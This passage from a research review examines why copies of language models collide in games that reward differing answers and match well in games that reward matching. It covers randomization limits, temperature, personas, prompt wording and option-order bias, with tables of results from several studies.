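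The lack of improvement in GPT-oss weakens the idea that matching depends on long chains of reasoning about a partner. It does not rule out brief reasoning about a partner, since "Most players will say 1" takes only one step. An improvement would not have proved that models consider their partner either, because reasoning can make answers more typical even when there is no partner.

### How far each explanation survives

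Shared defaults explain much of the agreement but not all of it, because a model that only repeated its defaults would not switch from 7 to 1 when matching is rewarded. A more flexible version of the skeptics' view is harder to reject. Models may have learned which answers suit matching problems and recall them when a prompt describes one. They would then be responding to the goal without working out what their partner will do.

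The evidence partly supports the claim that models reason about the other player. Many of them write about what the other player is likely to choose, and the changes in their answers suggest that this reasoning sometimes affects their choices. There is much less evidence that they predict a particular partner accurately. Some chose E and others chose A, they disagreed about what a light means, and telling them who their partner was changed what they wrote much more than how often they matched.

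## Why do copies of a model collide when they are rewarded for differing?

When the payoff rewards differing, two copies of a model still match 27% of the time on average, compared with 4% for two people. Some collisions are unavoidable, because copies with the same prompt have no way to decide who takes which answer. But the unavoidable share is small when there are many possible answers, so most of the 27% must have another cause.

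### The lowest possible agreement rate

Suppose a question has n possible answers and a model gives answer r with probability p_r. A copy with the same prompt has the same probabilities, so their agreement rate is

$$A = \sum_{r} p_r^2$$

To find the smallest possible value, write each p_r as 1/n + d_r, where d_r measures how much the model favors or neglects that answer. The probabilities add up to 1, so the d_r add up to 0, and multiplying out the squares leaves

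$$A = \frac{1}{n} + \sum_{r} d_r^2$$

Squares are never negative, so A is at least 1/n. It equals 1/n only if the model chooses uniformly at random. So two copies can differ at most (n − 1)/n of the time, unless something distinguishes them.

| Answers available | Lowest possible agreement | Most often two copies can differ | Agreement if one answer has a 50% share and the rest are equally likely |
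|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 12 (months) | 8.3% | 91.7% | 27% |
| 26 (letters) | 3.8% | 96.2% | 26% |

The last column shows how much a single favorite raises the chance of a match. A model that names September in half of its runs and chooses evenly among the other months in the rest matches its copy 27% of the time. Nearly all of these matches are on September.

Suppose a model decides Paris and Tokyo are too obvious and names Ouagadougou every time. This works well against a person who names a famous city, but it always fails against a copy, which follows the same reasoning and also names Ouagadougou. If the model then avoids Ouagadougou as the obvious obscure city, its copy does too, and both name the same new city.

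The answers Ballestero and colleagues collected in the differing arm include several such shared favorites. Quinoa was the models' second most common food, and kuru, a rare brain disease, was among their five most common diseases. One letter of the alphabet made up 33% of their answers on that topic. Two responses drawn at random from the mix of models would both give that letter 11% of the time, already well above the 3.8% minimum.

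Predicting the partner's choice doesn't separate copies either. If each copy predicts that the other will choose red, both choose blue. Yuan and colleagues had two copies repeatedly choose targets and predict each other's choices. The predictions were right more than 90% of the time when both copies had to take the same target, but only about 30% when they had to divide the targets.

Yuan and colleagues also extended the limit to any number of players. If N copies choose among K options, the chance that they all differ is at most (1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K)…(1 − (N − 1)/K), whatever the model, prompt or temperature. Two copies facing eight targets can differ at most 7/8 of the time. To take all eight in four steps, they must also differ when six, four and two targets remain, so their chance of taking all eight is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or 27%.

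### What players gain by sharing random numbers

The limit assumes that the players can't communicate. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, studied what changes if identical players can each draw a random number and broadcast it. They call players identical, or "homogeneous", if they all produce the same output from the same input and random numbers.

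With two players and two actions, the players can follow a rule such as "whoever drew the higher number takes the first action". Both know both numbers, so they agree on who takes which action. The rule fails only if they draw the same number. If each number has k random bits, this happens with probability 1/2^k, or about once in a thousand games when k is 10.

Patil and colleagues proved that when n identical players must take n different actions, their best possible chance of success is the chance that their n random numbers all differ. Two players who draw the same number, and have no other random numbers to use, must act alike and collide. If all the numbers differ, any fixed ranking of them gives each player a different action.

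They tested the idea on small neural networks trained by trial and error rather than on language models.

| How the networks choose | Two players, two actions | Three players, three actions |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the most likely action | 0% | 0% |
| Each draws an action at random | 50% | 22% |
| Share random numbers and rank them | 100% | 100% |

Adding noise to the networks without ranking the players did no better than drawing actions at random. The differing game allows no broadcast, so language models playing it can't use the ranking method, and the 1/n limit still applies.

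On the twelve topics used by Ballestero and colleagues, the limit averages about 2% at most, far below what the models achieved.

### Models know enough answers

One possible explanation for the 27% is that models can't produce many answers. To test this, Ballestero and colleagues asked models to list 100 valid answers on each topic, or every answer for months and letters. They repeated this 50 times per topic with the fourteen models they could still test.

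Every model listed all twelve months, and on most of the open-ended topics the average list had more than 90 valid answers. DeepSeek Qwen 14B gave the shortest lists, naming 57 valid athletes on average. Choosing uniformly from even 57 athletes would give a self-agreement below 2%.

The models use only a small part of the valid answers they can list. GPT-4o listed at least 93 on each of the ten open-ended topics, but in 50 runs of the differing game it gave only about seven different answers per topic. Gemma 3 27B listed more than 90 but gave fewer than two different answers per topic in the game.

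### Choosing at random from a list

Models may also collide because they are bad at choosing randomly. Ballestero and colleagues showed each model a list it had written and asked it to select one item so that every item had an equal chance. The prompt didn't mention another player or a reward. They then compared these random choices with one another and with the same models' answers in the differing game.

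| What the two players do | Copies of one model | All pairs of models |
|---|---|---|
| Both try to differ | 26% | 8% |
| Both choose at random from their own lists | 12% | 3% |
| One tries to differ, the other chooses at random | 4% | 3% |

Copies that chose at random matched less than half as often as copies that tried to differ. The models could therefore have played the differing game better, but they mostly reasoned about obscure answers instead of randomizing.

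Their random choices were still far from uniform. Most lists had close to 100 answers, but a self-agreement of 12% is what a player would get by choosing evenly from about eight. The collisions therefore come partly from poor randomizing and partly from choosing a poor strategy.

The 4% in the last row has a different cause. It is far below 19%, the average of the two self-agreement rates, so the two prompts must lead the same model to favor quite different answers. Ballestero and colleagues likewise attribute part of the improvement to breaking the symmetry between the players. Two copies could match as rarely as two people do, but only if someone gave them different instructions.

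The test also changed two things at once by giving the models a written list and telling them to randomize. Giving models a list in the differing game, without telling them how to choose, would show how much the list itself helps.

### Models as random number generators

Models also randomize poorly outside these topics. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) asked six older models to flip a fair coin at several temperatures. The table shows how often each answered heads.

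| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65% | 93% | 89% | 80% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 86% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81% | 80% | 81% | 74% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

People are biased too. In earlier research, about 80% of the coin sequences people made up began with heads. Two people with that bias would match 68% of the time, while copies of these models at temperature 1 would match 69% to 100% of the time.

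Newer models have the same problem. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on fifteen probability distributions. When a model wrote 1,000 numbers in one reply, the best model passed a statistical test on 40% of the distributions. When each number came from a separate request, ten of the eleven passed on none of the distributions.

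A model that writes many numbers in one reply can use the earlier ones to correct an imbalance. Copies in a differing game have no access to each other's answers, so the relevant evidence comes from separate requests.

Zhao and colleagues also asked six models to write image descriptions of a person in a coat, with the coat's color uniformly distributed over seven options. Each description came from a separate request. The color shares they report imply the following self-agreement rates, where the lowest possible rate is 14%.

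| Model | Most common color | Implied self-agreement |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Green, 28% | 19% |
| Qwen3 32B | Red, 39% | 28% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Green, 55% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | Green, 54% | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Red, 54% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Green, 96% | 92% |

Models may work out the right probabilities and still not choose according to them. Wang (2026), in *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, told four recent models to choose between two states according to a rule from physics that gives each state a probability. Two of the models wrote out the correct probability in their reasoning, but all four always chose the more likely state. In one reply, the model wrote that it had no random number generator, so "I took the more likely outcome rather than drawing a true random sample".

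When a program supplied a random number, the models in Wang's test made their choices with the right frequencies. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that strong models can generate fairly good random numbers by running code or by working through a generator's steps in writing.

Random number generators need a starting value, called a seed, and two copies that use the same seed get the same "random" number. Code often contains a fixed seed, so two copies that write such code may make the same choice. If the model has to make up the seed, the copies may both pick the same one.

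Another method asks the model to write a random string first and derive its answer from that. But models tend to repeat patterns in their strings, and *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this makes the answers correlated as well. Models can also take their randomness from the prompt. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) found in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* that reasoning models often calculate a choice from an identifier in the prompt, so copies given the same identifier act alike, while copies given private random numbers choose almost independently.

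### Raising the temperature

A higher temperature can make copies collide less often. Suppose a model names one city 90% of the time and each of ten others 1% of the time, so its self-agreement is 81%. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 replaces each probability with its square root and rescales the results to add up to 1. The favorite drops to 49%, the others rise to 5% each, and self-agreement falls to 26%.

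That is a large improvement, but the collision rate is still well above the 9% that uniform choice among eleven cities would give. The same change would hurt the model in a matching game, where it would win 26% of the time instead of 81%.

Ballestero and colleagues found this tradeoff in real models when they reran all three arms at each model's highest and lowest allowed temperatures. At the highest temperature, self-agreement fell in every arm, which helped models differ but made them worse at matching. At the lowest, it rose in every arm. At both temperatures, people were still better at differing and models were still better at matching.

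These results cover only ten models. Three others produced unintelligible text at extreme temperatures, which limits how far a user can raise the temperature. Van Koevering and Kleinberg also got unintelligible text at temperatures above 1.5.

A higher temperature may also change the wording of an answer more than its content. Two copies can word their reasoning differently and still choose the same city. Wang reports that a higher temperature changed how models phrased their answers but not how often they chose a less favorable option.

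### Giving models a die

In November 2026, Wang tested whether models would use a reliable source of randomness if given one. Each model had a "die" that returned one of the available options at random. The model could decide whether to roll it, how much weight to give each option, and whether to follow the result.

In the main task, each team member takes one of three roles and can see the roles of six teammates. Every teammate with the same role counts as a conflict, and the goal is to have no conflicts. Each decision comes from a separate query with no memory of earlier ones.

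In the important test, a greedy player gets stuck. Three teammates have role A, two have role B, and one shares role C with the player. Staying leaves one conflict, switching to B creates two, and switching to A creates three. Staying is the best immediate choice, but if everyone in this position stays, the conflicts never disappear.

The table shows how often each model left this position by rolling the die. It also shows the result for a group of 81 players that started from a random arrangement.

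| Model | Left with the die | Left without the die | Conflicts in the group of 81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 of 96 | 0 of 96 | 0, reached in round 22 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4 of 2,096 | 0 of 400 | 17 after 40 rounds |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 of 496 | 0 of 96 | 17 after 40 rounds |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 of 2,096 | 0 of 400 | 22 after 40 rounds |

On average, Claude Opus 5.5 put a weight of 0.74 on staying, 0.26 on the role with one extra conflict and 0.003 on the role with two. In the group of 81, occasionally accepting an extra conflict let it escape arrangements that no single improvement could fix. It never rolled for a player without a conflict, so the rolling stopped once no conflicts remained. From a second random start, it reached zero conflicts in round 34.

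Wang asked Claude Opus 5.5 for its reasons in a separate set of 96 queries. In all ten replies where it chose to leave, the model argued that the teammate with the same role faces the same situation, so identical choices would preserve the conflict and a random roll can break the tie. Copies face the same problem in a game that rewards differing. The argument does not quite fit the group of 81, where neighbors never moved at the same time and the rolls helped because they let players leave a dead end.

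A second task shows that a die isn't always useful. Twelve players moved around a three-lane track, six in each direction, and two players who met head-on had to choose compatible moves to pass. When a blocked player saw the same situation again without a die, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its answer about half the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so about one time in twenty.

The die helped GPT-6.2 Astra, cutting the average number of its twelve players stuck in a round from about three to less than one and a half. For Claude Opus 5.5, whose answers already varied, the die only added noise. Its players took longer to sort themselves into one-way lanes, finishing in round 76 instead of 62 from one start and in round 72 instead of 49 from another.

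Each of these track results comes from a single run, so the exact rounds mean little. Still, GPT-6.2 Astra often rolled the die on the track but never used it to leave the stuck position in the role task. Access to randomness is therefore not enough, since a model must also use it when needed.

Neither task is the one-shot differing game. If a model rolled a die to choose among 100 cities with equal probability, it would match its copy only 1% of the time. Offering the same tool in the differing arm would show whether models randomize this way without being told to.

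### Giving copies different personas

Copies with the same probabilities can give different answers by chance, and different prompts can make the probabilities themselves differ. Ballestero and colleagues varied the prompts by assigning each run one of 50 profiles based on human participants, such as a 31-year-old teacher with a college education.

The personas lowered self-agreement in all three arms and brought the models closer to people. This made the models better at differing, but people were still significantly better at it. Giving a model a different age or occupation apparently changes its choice of unusual answer less than real experience changes a person's.

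When the researchers paired all the models with one another, the personas made matching worse. They also did not improve differing, where using different models already supplies some variety.

### What randomness can repair

How much copies gain from randomizing better depends on the number of players and the number of possible answers. The table shows how often all the copies would give different answers if each chose perfectly at random.

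| Task | Success with perfect randomizing |
|---|---|
| Two copies, 100 cities | 99% |
| Two copies, 12 months | 92% |
| Two copies, two documents to read | 50% |
| Three copies, three jobs | 22% |
| Five copies, five jobs | 4% |

Choosing at random could prevent almost all collisions on open-ended topics. In the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, it could reduce average self-agreement from 27% to about 2%, below the human rate. But it isn't enough in the hiring example, where two agents should read different documents, because they would still pick the same one half the time. If five copies had to divide five jobs this way, at least two would almost always choose the same job.

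These tasks need an asymmetry, something that makes one player's answer probabilities differ from another's. Yuan and colleagues showed how much difference is needed in terms of the two players' overlap, which is the sum, over all answers, of the smaller of their two probabilities. The overlap is 1 for identical players and 0 for players who never give the same answer. The agreement rate is at least the overlap squared, divided by n, the number of possible answers.

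With 12 months, for example, an overlap of one half lowers the minimum agreement from 8.3% to 2.1%. Only an overlap of zero guarantees that the players differ. Replacing a copy with another model reduces the overlap, which is why different models match only about 7% of the time in the differing game. They can still match because both models may give some of the same answers.

Giving two copies different labels may not be enough to make them act differently. Yuan and colleagues called one copy "Leader" and the other "Follower" and had them divide eight colored balls within ten steps. At temperature 0, the copies never succeeded, with or without the labels. The labels don't specify which copy should take which balls, so both copies chose the same ball and, after a collision, both switched to the same new ball.

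The labels became useful when the prompt also asked each copy to work out how the whole team should divide the targets and then take the part that matched its role. In a larger test at temperature 0.7, this raised the success rate from 41% with an ordinary reasoning prompt to 99%. Similarity helps here because copies that reason alike tend to arrive at the same division, and their roles then determine who takes which part. Different models may choose different divisions, so this method could be harder for a mixed team to use.

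## How does the wording of the prompt change the result?

Asking each copy to plan for the whole team is a deliberate use of wording, but wording can also change an agreement rate unintentionally. A researcher may then attribute to the payoff or the model a difference caused by a sentence in the prompt.

### An instruction that only some arms contain

Ballestero and colleagues at first left the request to "think thoroughly" out of the picking prompt. When they added it in a rerun, self-agreement in picking fell from 57% to 45%, and agreement across all pairs of models fell from 35% to 26%.

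The table shows how the prompt's wording changes the two incentive effects for the fourteen models in the rerun. Their self-agreement averaged about 73% in the matching arm and 26% in the differing arm.

| | Original picking prompt | With the request to think |
|---|---|---|
| Self-agreement when picking | 57% | 45% |
| Rise when matching pays | 73 − 57 = 16 points | 73 − 45 = 28 points |
| Fall when differing pays | 57 − 26 = 31 points | 45 − 26 = 19 points |
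| Total response | 47 points | 47 points |

The total stays at 47 because the picking rate cancels out, leaving only the difference between the two games. The choice of control changes how that total is split between the two incentives. With the original prompt, models seem to respond about twice as strongly to the reward for differing as to the reward for matching. With the closer control, the reward for matching has the larger effect. Models therefore respond to the payoff rule, but which reward affects them more depends on a five-word instruction.

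The pattern is similar across all pairs of models. If we use the sixteen-model rates of 52% for matching and 8% for differing, the matching effect grows from about 17 points to 26 and the differing effect shrinks from about 27 to 18.

The request also changes the estimate of habit. Copies agreed 43 percentage points more often than people did without the request, and 31 points more often with it. Nobody has given people the same request, which might lower their agreement too.

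The new control gives the arms the same instruction, but it does not make models think equally long in each. Phi-4-reasoning wrote a third less when asked to think. The other thirteen models' combined output rose from about 74,000 sentences to 101,000, less than half of the 216,000 they wrote in the matching arm. This difference is acceptable because any extra thinking that the payoff rule provokes is part of the rule's effect.

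Two other differences do matter. The picking prompt still leaves out the second player and the reward. A stricter control would include both and promise the reward for any valid answer. The rerun also took place after the main experiment, so updates to the models may explain part of the drop. Running the old and new picking prompts on the same day would rule that out.

### Who the partner is

In the main experiment, the prompt described the partner as "another LLM". Ballestero and colleagues reran both games with the partner described as "another person" or as "another person, who is using an identical copy of you". They used a regression that controls for the model and the topic to estimate how each new description changed self-agreement. Every model answered every topic under both the old and the new description, so each estimate is the average change.

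| Description of the partner | Change in matching arm (standard error) | Change in differing arm (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| A person using an identical copy | +0.017 (0.005) | −0.020 (0.005) |
| Another person | +0.009 (0.005), not significant | +0.012 (0.004) |

Mentioning a copy in the prompt slightly improved performance in both games. In the differing game, it would lower self-agreement from about 27% to 25%, compared with 4% for people. Mentioning a person made models slightly worse at differing.

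The descriptions had a much larger effect on what the models wrote. When models mentioned their partner, they mostly described it as the prompt had, according to a judge model. In the matching arm, mentioning a copy sharply increased reasoning based on Schelling salience, mostly in place of secondary salience. In the differing arm, it led to more discussion of randomizing, and DeepSeek-R1's reasoning grew from about 179 to 294 sentences per run.

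The models evidently took in the information, but it helped little. In the differing game, a player who faces a copy should randomize, and models do that badly even when they identify randomizing as the right strategy. In the matching game, an answer that works with another language model probably works with a copy too, so the models had little reason to change their answers.

Even when the prompt told the model it faced "another person," Ballestero and colleagues compared two runs of the same model, so the result does not show how often a model would match a real person. When trying to match, the models overwhelmingly chose Toyota, while people favored Ford. A model that switched to Ford in every run would match people more often, but its runs would not match each other any more often. Comparing the models' answers under this prompt with the human participants' answers would show how often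 the two match, without any new data.

Equivalent descriptions of a partner can have different effects. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. The prompt told models how similar their partner was to them, as a percentage. Models cooperated less when the researchers replaced "similar" with "different" or "dissimilar" and subtracted the percentage from 100, although the information was the same. The copy effect of about two points comes from a single phrase that also introduces a person, so "another copy of you" might produce a different number.

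### Hints about what to choose

A researcher can also add advice about which answer to choose. Aharon and colleagues tried three such hints on the multiple-choice questions from Amsterdam and Nottingham:

- The "saliency" prompt recommends an option that is entirely different from the others.
- The "all-features" prompt defines four ways in which an option can stand out and ranks them. The model should look first for a unique option, then for an extreme one, then for a central one, and finally for the only option that lacks some property.
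- The "culture" prompt places the model in Amsterdam or Nottingham and asks what a person from there would like to do or obtain. In the guessing and matching tasks it also replaces the other language model with a human partner from the same city.

The table shows the normalized index, which is about 1 at chance. The model scores are averages of the Llama and Qwen results over both sets of questions.

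| Prompt | Picking | Matching | Matching minus picking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 2.00 | 2.20 | +0.20 |
| Saliency | 2.35 | 2.14 | −0.21 |
| All-features | 1.94 | 2.02 | +0.08 |
| Culture | 2.57 | 2.59 | +0.02 |
| *People, no hint* | 1.16 | 2.02 | +0.86 |

Only the culture prompt clearly improved matching, by 0.39 on average. But it also raised agreement in picking, where the models had no reason to match, by 0.57, so they agreed almost as often without a reason to match as with one. The prompt made their answers more uniform without making them respond more to the incentive.

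Mentioning the city and asking the model to think about what people there would like seems to be enough to produce most of this improvement. The human partner cannot explain most of it, because the picking version of the culture prompt has no partner. On the question about times of the week, models given this hint nearly always chose Saturday night. They scored 4.67 out of 5 when picking and 4.74 when trying to match.

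#### Does a hinted score measure the same ability?

If the prompt said "choose Ontario", every copy would comply and the score would be perfect, but it would measure obedience, because the prompt's writer would have solved the matching problem for the players. The saliency prompt comes close to this on the question with four US states and Ontario, the odd one out. With that hint, models scored 4.96 out of 5 when picking.

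People favored Florida on that question, so the hint led the models to agree on an answer that most people did not choose. The same happened with the five prizes, where the saliency prompt raised the models' matching score from 2.71 to 3.25 but made "win nothing" their favorite, while people chose money. Models can therefore coordinate better with each other but worse with people.

Aharon and colleagues pooled answers from people and GPT-oss-120B and compared the pool's index with that of people alone. On the Nottingham matching questions, adding the model lowered the index by 0.87 without a hint, 1.04 with the saliency prompt, 0.66 with the all-features prompt and 0.49 with the culture prompt. On the Amsterdam questions, it lowered the index by 0.54 without a hint and by less than 0.1 with any of the three prompts. So hints can help a model coordinate with people, but no single hint was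 best in both cities. These figures understate or overstate the effect on mixed pairs, since only about half the pairs in an evenly mixed pool contain both a person and a model.

Hints are reasonable for someone who writes the prompts for a whole team and wants its members to match. They are less useful for measuring what models can do without preparation. A firm usually controls only its own agent's prompt, so a good intermediate test would pair runs that received the hint with runs that did not.

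### The same payoffs in a different story

The studies of story wording mostly use games like the prisoner's dilemma, where a player can gain at the other's expense. Matching and differing games lack that temptation, so the effect sizes may not carry over, but they give an idea of how much wording can change a result when the payoffs stay fixed.

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 stories about high-stakes decisions, such as whether two rival states should limit autonomous weapons. Each story implies a payoff structure without giving numbers. In the prisoner's dilemma and in chicken, a standoff that ends badly if neither player yields, adding numbers to the same stories raised the share of equilibrium play by 7.7 percentage points and lowered the share of outcomes with the highest joint payoff by 10.6 points. When the researchers removed the stories from 490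 prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, models chose the equilibrium action, defection, about 91% of the time.

The averages combine models that responded very differently. The share of outcomes with the highest joint payoff fell by 15 to 30 points for some models, including the GPT-5 family, and hardly changed for Claude 4.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o. For comparison, when Cobben and colleagues reran identical prompts five times, the overall score had a standard deviation of only 1.6 points.

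The benchmark also has 180 matching scenarios. In these, the models succeeded about 80% of the time with the story alone and 85% with the payoffs added. A slightly different set of models could explain a gap this small. Explicit numbers may matter less when the players' interests coincide.

Models can also choose differently when a game is framed as business rather than as sharing between friends. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) compared these framings across three models and four games, and found that cooperation was 31 points higher between friends. This is weaker evidence than a new experiment because the study reconstructed its rates from published results, although it applied a cautious 30% discount to the models' sensitivity.

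#### A vote that wording reversed

The largest shift appears in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), which asked 82 models to vote for A or B in an imaginary election among all living people. A voters always survive, but B voters die if B gets less than half the votes. One prompt stated that choosing A guarantees survival, while the other stated that B voters die if A wins a majority and that everyone survives if B does. Each model answered each prompt 20 times.

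| Prompt | Chose A | Chose B | No valid choice | Implied agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that A is safe | 1,472 | 70 | 98 | 91% |
| Says that everyone survives if B wins | 346 | 1,128 | 166 | 64% |

The last column is the chance that two valid answers from the pool match. Changing the wording lowered this chance by 27 points and reversed the majority answer.

Wang and Zhang treat the two prompts as logically equivalent, which they are except in an exact tie. But readers of the second prompt have to infer that A is safe. Part of the effect may therefore come from leaving this fact implicit rather than from a more cooperative tone. Adding "anyone who chooses A will survive" to the second prompt would separate these two possible causes.

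The agreement rate alone can miss an effect of wording. The three Mistral models chose A in all 59 of their valid answers to the first prompt and B in all 60 answers to the second. Their agreement rate was 100% for each prompt, but no answer to the first prompt matched any answer to the second. If two firms used the same model but described the task differently, their choices could differ every time, which would help them only if the payoff rewarded differing.

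### Units, languages and answer formats

According to game theory, multiplying every payoff by the same positive number should not affect a player who cares only about those payoffs. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied the penalties in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Cooperation rates changed in all five models, often in opposite directions, so the average across models described none of them well. When no penalty in the prompt exceeded 1, all five cooperated more when told "You are selfish" than when told "You are cooperative".

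*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* found much less sensitivity to payoffs. Its models behaved similarly when the researchers added 3 or 7 units for a player whose partner cooperated, and the overall pattern remained when they replaced the numbers with a ranking of outcomes. The two studies changed the numbers in different ways, so their results do not contradict each other. Ballestero and colleagues offered only "a reward" in their matching and differing prompts, and replacing that with "1 point" and "1,000 points" would be an easy test of whether the size of the reward matters.

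Translation can introduce errors that look like cultural differences. *FAIRGAME* (2025), a program for running such games, uses prompts that were machine-translated into French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Chinese and then edited by native speakers. Han and colleagues reused these prompts and noticed that the Arabic and Chinese versions list penalties but tell the model to maximize its reward. A difference between the Arabic and English results could come from that instruction. Open-ended questions can also be hard to translate, since Chinese has no direct equivalent of "name a letter of the alphabet".

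The instructions on how to answer also matter. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) had three small open models play 121 games that people had already played. Llama's choices looked almost random when it had to reply with just a letter. They resembled people's, with a correlation of 0.89 across games, after the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, used a second model to discard illogical replies and then extracted the choice. Wang and Zhang allowed only "A" or "B", which may have made their models more dependent on the surface wording.

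Cera Palatsi and colleagues also rewrote the game instructions. They changed "opponent" to "other player" because words like "opponent" made models recall textbook games. Some models defected to beat the other player even when this lowered their own score, so the researchers explained in the new prompt that only a player's own points counted. These corrections are sensible, but the researchers kept revising until the answers seemed plausible, and anyone who does this risks stopping when the results fit their expectations. Developing the wording on practice questions and then testing it on new ones reduces that risk.

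### Measuring how much the wording matters

A study of matching and differing can measure its own sensitivity to wording as follows:

1. Write one base prompt for all the arms and change only the payoff rule. In the picking arm, keep the second player and promise the reward for any valid answer.
2. Before collecting data, write at least five paraphrases of the base prompt. Vary the description of the partner, the word for the reward and the order of the sentences. Ask someone outside the project to check that every version states the same rules equally explicitly.
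3. Use every paraphrase in every arm, with the same number of runs and in the same week.
4. Calculate self-agreement separately for each paraphrase and then average the results. Pooling the answers first would mix in pairs that saw different prompts. With two prompts like those that reversed Mistral's vote, the pooled rate would be about 50% although each prompt gives 100%.
5. Calculate the matching and differing effects for each paraphrase, and report how much they vary alongside the sampling error.
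6. Report agreement between runs that saw different paraphrases as a separate result, since it is closer to what happens when two firms write their own prompts.

Suppose five paraphrases give matching effects of 28, 20, 31, 12 and 24 points, each with a standard error of 2 points. The average is 23 and the standard deviation across paraphrases is 7.4. A researcher who used only the first paraphrase would report 28 points with a 95% interval of about 24 to 32, which excludes the average. Ten times as many runs would cut each paraphrase's standard error to about 0.6 points but leave most of the variation between paraphrases. The average over the five paraphrases has a standard error of about 7.4/√5, or 3.3 points, and only adding more paraphrases would reduce it substantially.

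## How does the order of the answer options distort the result?

Many models favor an option because of its place in the list. On a four-option exam where the correct answer appears in each position equally often, a model that always chooses the first option scores 25%, no better than guessing. But if two copies of that model see the same list, they choose the same option every time, so position bias alone makes them succeed in every round of a matching game and fail in every round of a differing game.

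### An example with four options

Suppose a model chooses the first of four options with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1. If two copies see the options in the same order, both choose the first option 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and the same later option 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 3% of the time, so they agree 52% of the time.

If the researcher shuffles each copy's list independently, agreement falls to 25%. Each of the four options is equally likely to be at the top of a copy's list, so each copy is equally likely to name any of them. The copies agree 52% of the time when their lists start with the same option, which happens in a quarter of cases, and 16% of the time otherwise.

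| Lists the two copies see | Agreement rate | Reward when matching | Reward when differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same order | 52% | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Independently shuffled | 25% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Always a different option first | 16% | 0.16 | 0.84 |

When the options are shuffled separately for each copy, the copies differ as often as two perfect randomizers would, even though the model randomizes badly, because the randomness comes from the researcher's shuffling program. If a firm then gave both copies the same list, they would choose the same option about twice as often as they did in the experiment.

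The last row exceeds the 75% limit for two copies with the same prompt because the different lists break the symmetry between them. A model that always chose the first option would differ from its copy every time. Someone deploying several copies could use this to make them diverge by starting each copy's list with a different option.

### Two scores from the same data

Suppose a researcher runs the same model 100 times, 25 times with each of four option orders, and each order puts a different option first. If the researcher calculates agreement within each order and averages the results, the score is about 52%. If the researcher pools all 100 answers first, the score is about 25%, because each option collects about 25 answers. Both scores are correct, but the first measures agreement between copies that see the same order, while the second measures agreement between copies whose orders are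 drawn independently from the four.

The gap between the scores has a simple form. Let p_o(r) be the probability that the model names answer r when it sees order o. Then

$$A_{\text{shared}} - A_{\text{independent}} = \sum_{r} \text{Var}_o\left[p_o(r)\right]$$

where the variance is taken across orders. In the example, each answer has probability 0.7 under one order and 0.1 under the other three, so its variance is 0.0675. Four answers give 0.27, which is the difference between 52% and 25%. A variance can't be negative, so sharing an order never lowers the average agreement between copies of a model.

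Option order can lower agreement between different models. If one model chooses the first of four options 70% of the time, another chooses the last 70% of the time, and both split their remaining choices evenly, they agree 16% of the time when they see the same order and 25% when the order is shuffled separately for each.

*Do Language Models Mix?* shows the pooling problem in practice. In one version of its two-action game, the prizes gave the player no reason to prefer either action. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash each chose the first-listed action in 348 to 355 of 360 replies. The study listed each action first equally often, so each action's overall share was close to 50% and the choices looked random. Two runs with the same order would nearly always agree, but an agreement rate calculated from the pooled replies would be about 50%.

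### How the main experiments handled order

Aharon and colleagues seem to have pooled their three random orders before calculating the index, although they do not say so explicitly. If they pooled them, only about a third of the pairs they scored had the same option order.

Pooling over three orders removes only part of the effect of position. A model that always chooses the first of five options would score 5, the maximum, on the normalized index within each order. When the orders are pooled, a third of pairs share an order and always match. The other pairs have a one in five chance of matching, because they match only if their two orders start with the same option. The expected agreement rate is about 46%, or 2.3 on the index. This model ignores the content of the options, yet it would outscore the people on the Nottingham matching questions, who averaged 2.18.

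Three random orders are also too few to put each of the five options in every position equally often. There is a 52% chance that at least two of the three orders start with the same option, and a model that tends to pick whatever is listed first would then seem to prefer that option. This may have contributed to the models' preference for chocolate over money. Comparing the answers under each order would show whether it did.

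The same issue affects the finding that more reasoning did not improve matching, because GPT-oss-120B's long arguments often ended at the first option of a shuffled list. Suppose that at low effort a model names one of five options 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, regardless of order. Two of its answers then match 40% of the time. If at high effort it always chooses the first option, matching within each order rises to 100%, but matching pooled over three orders with different first options falls to about 33%. More reasoning would then have improved matching between copies that see the same order while reducing it between copies that see different orders. Aharon and colleagues could check for this by recalculating their scores within each order.

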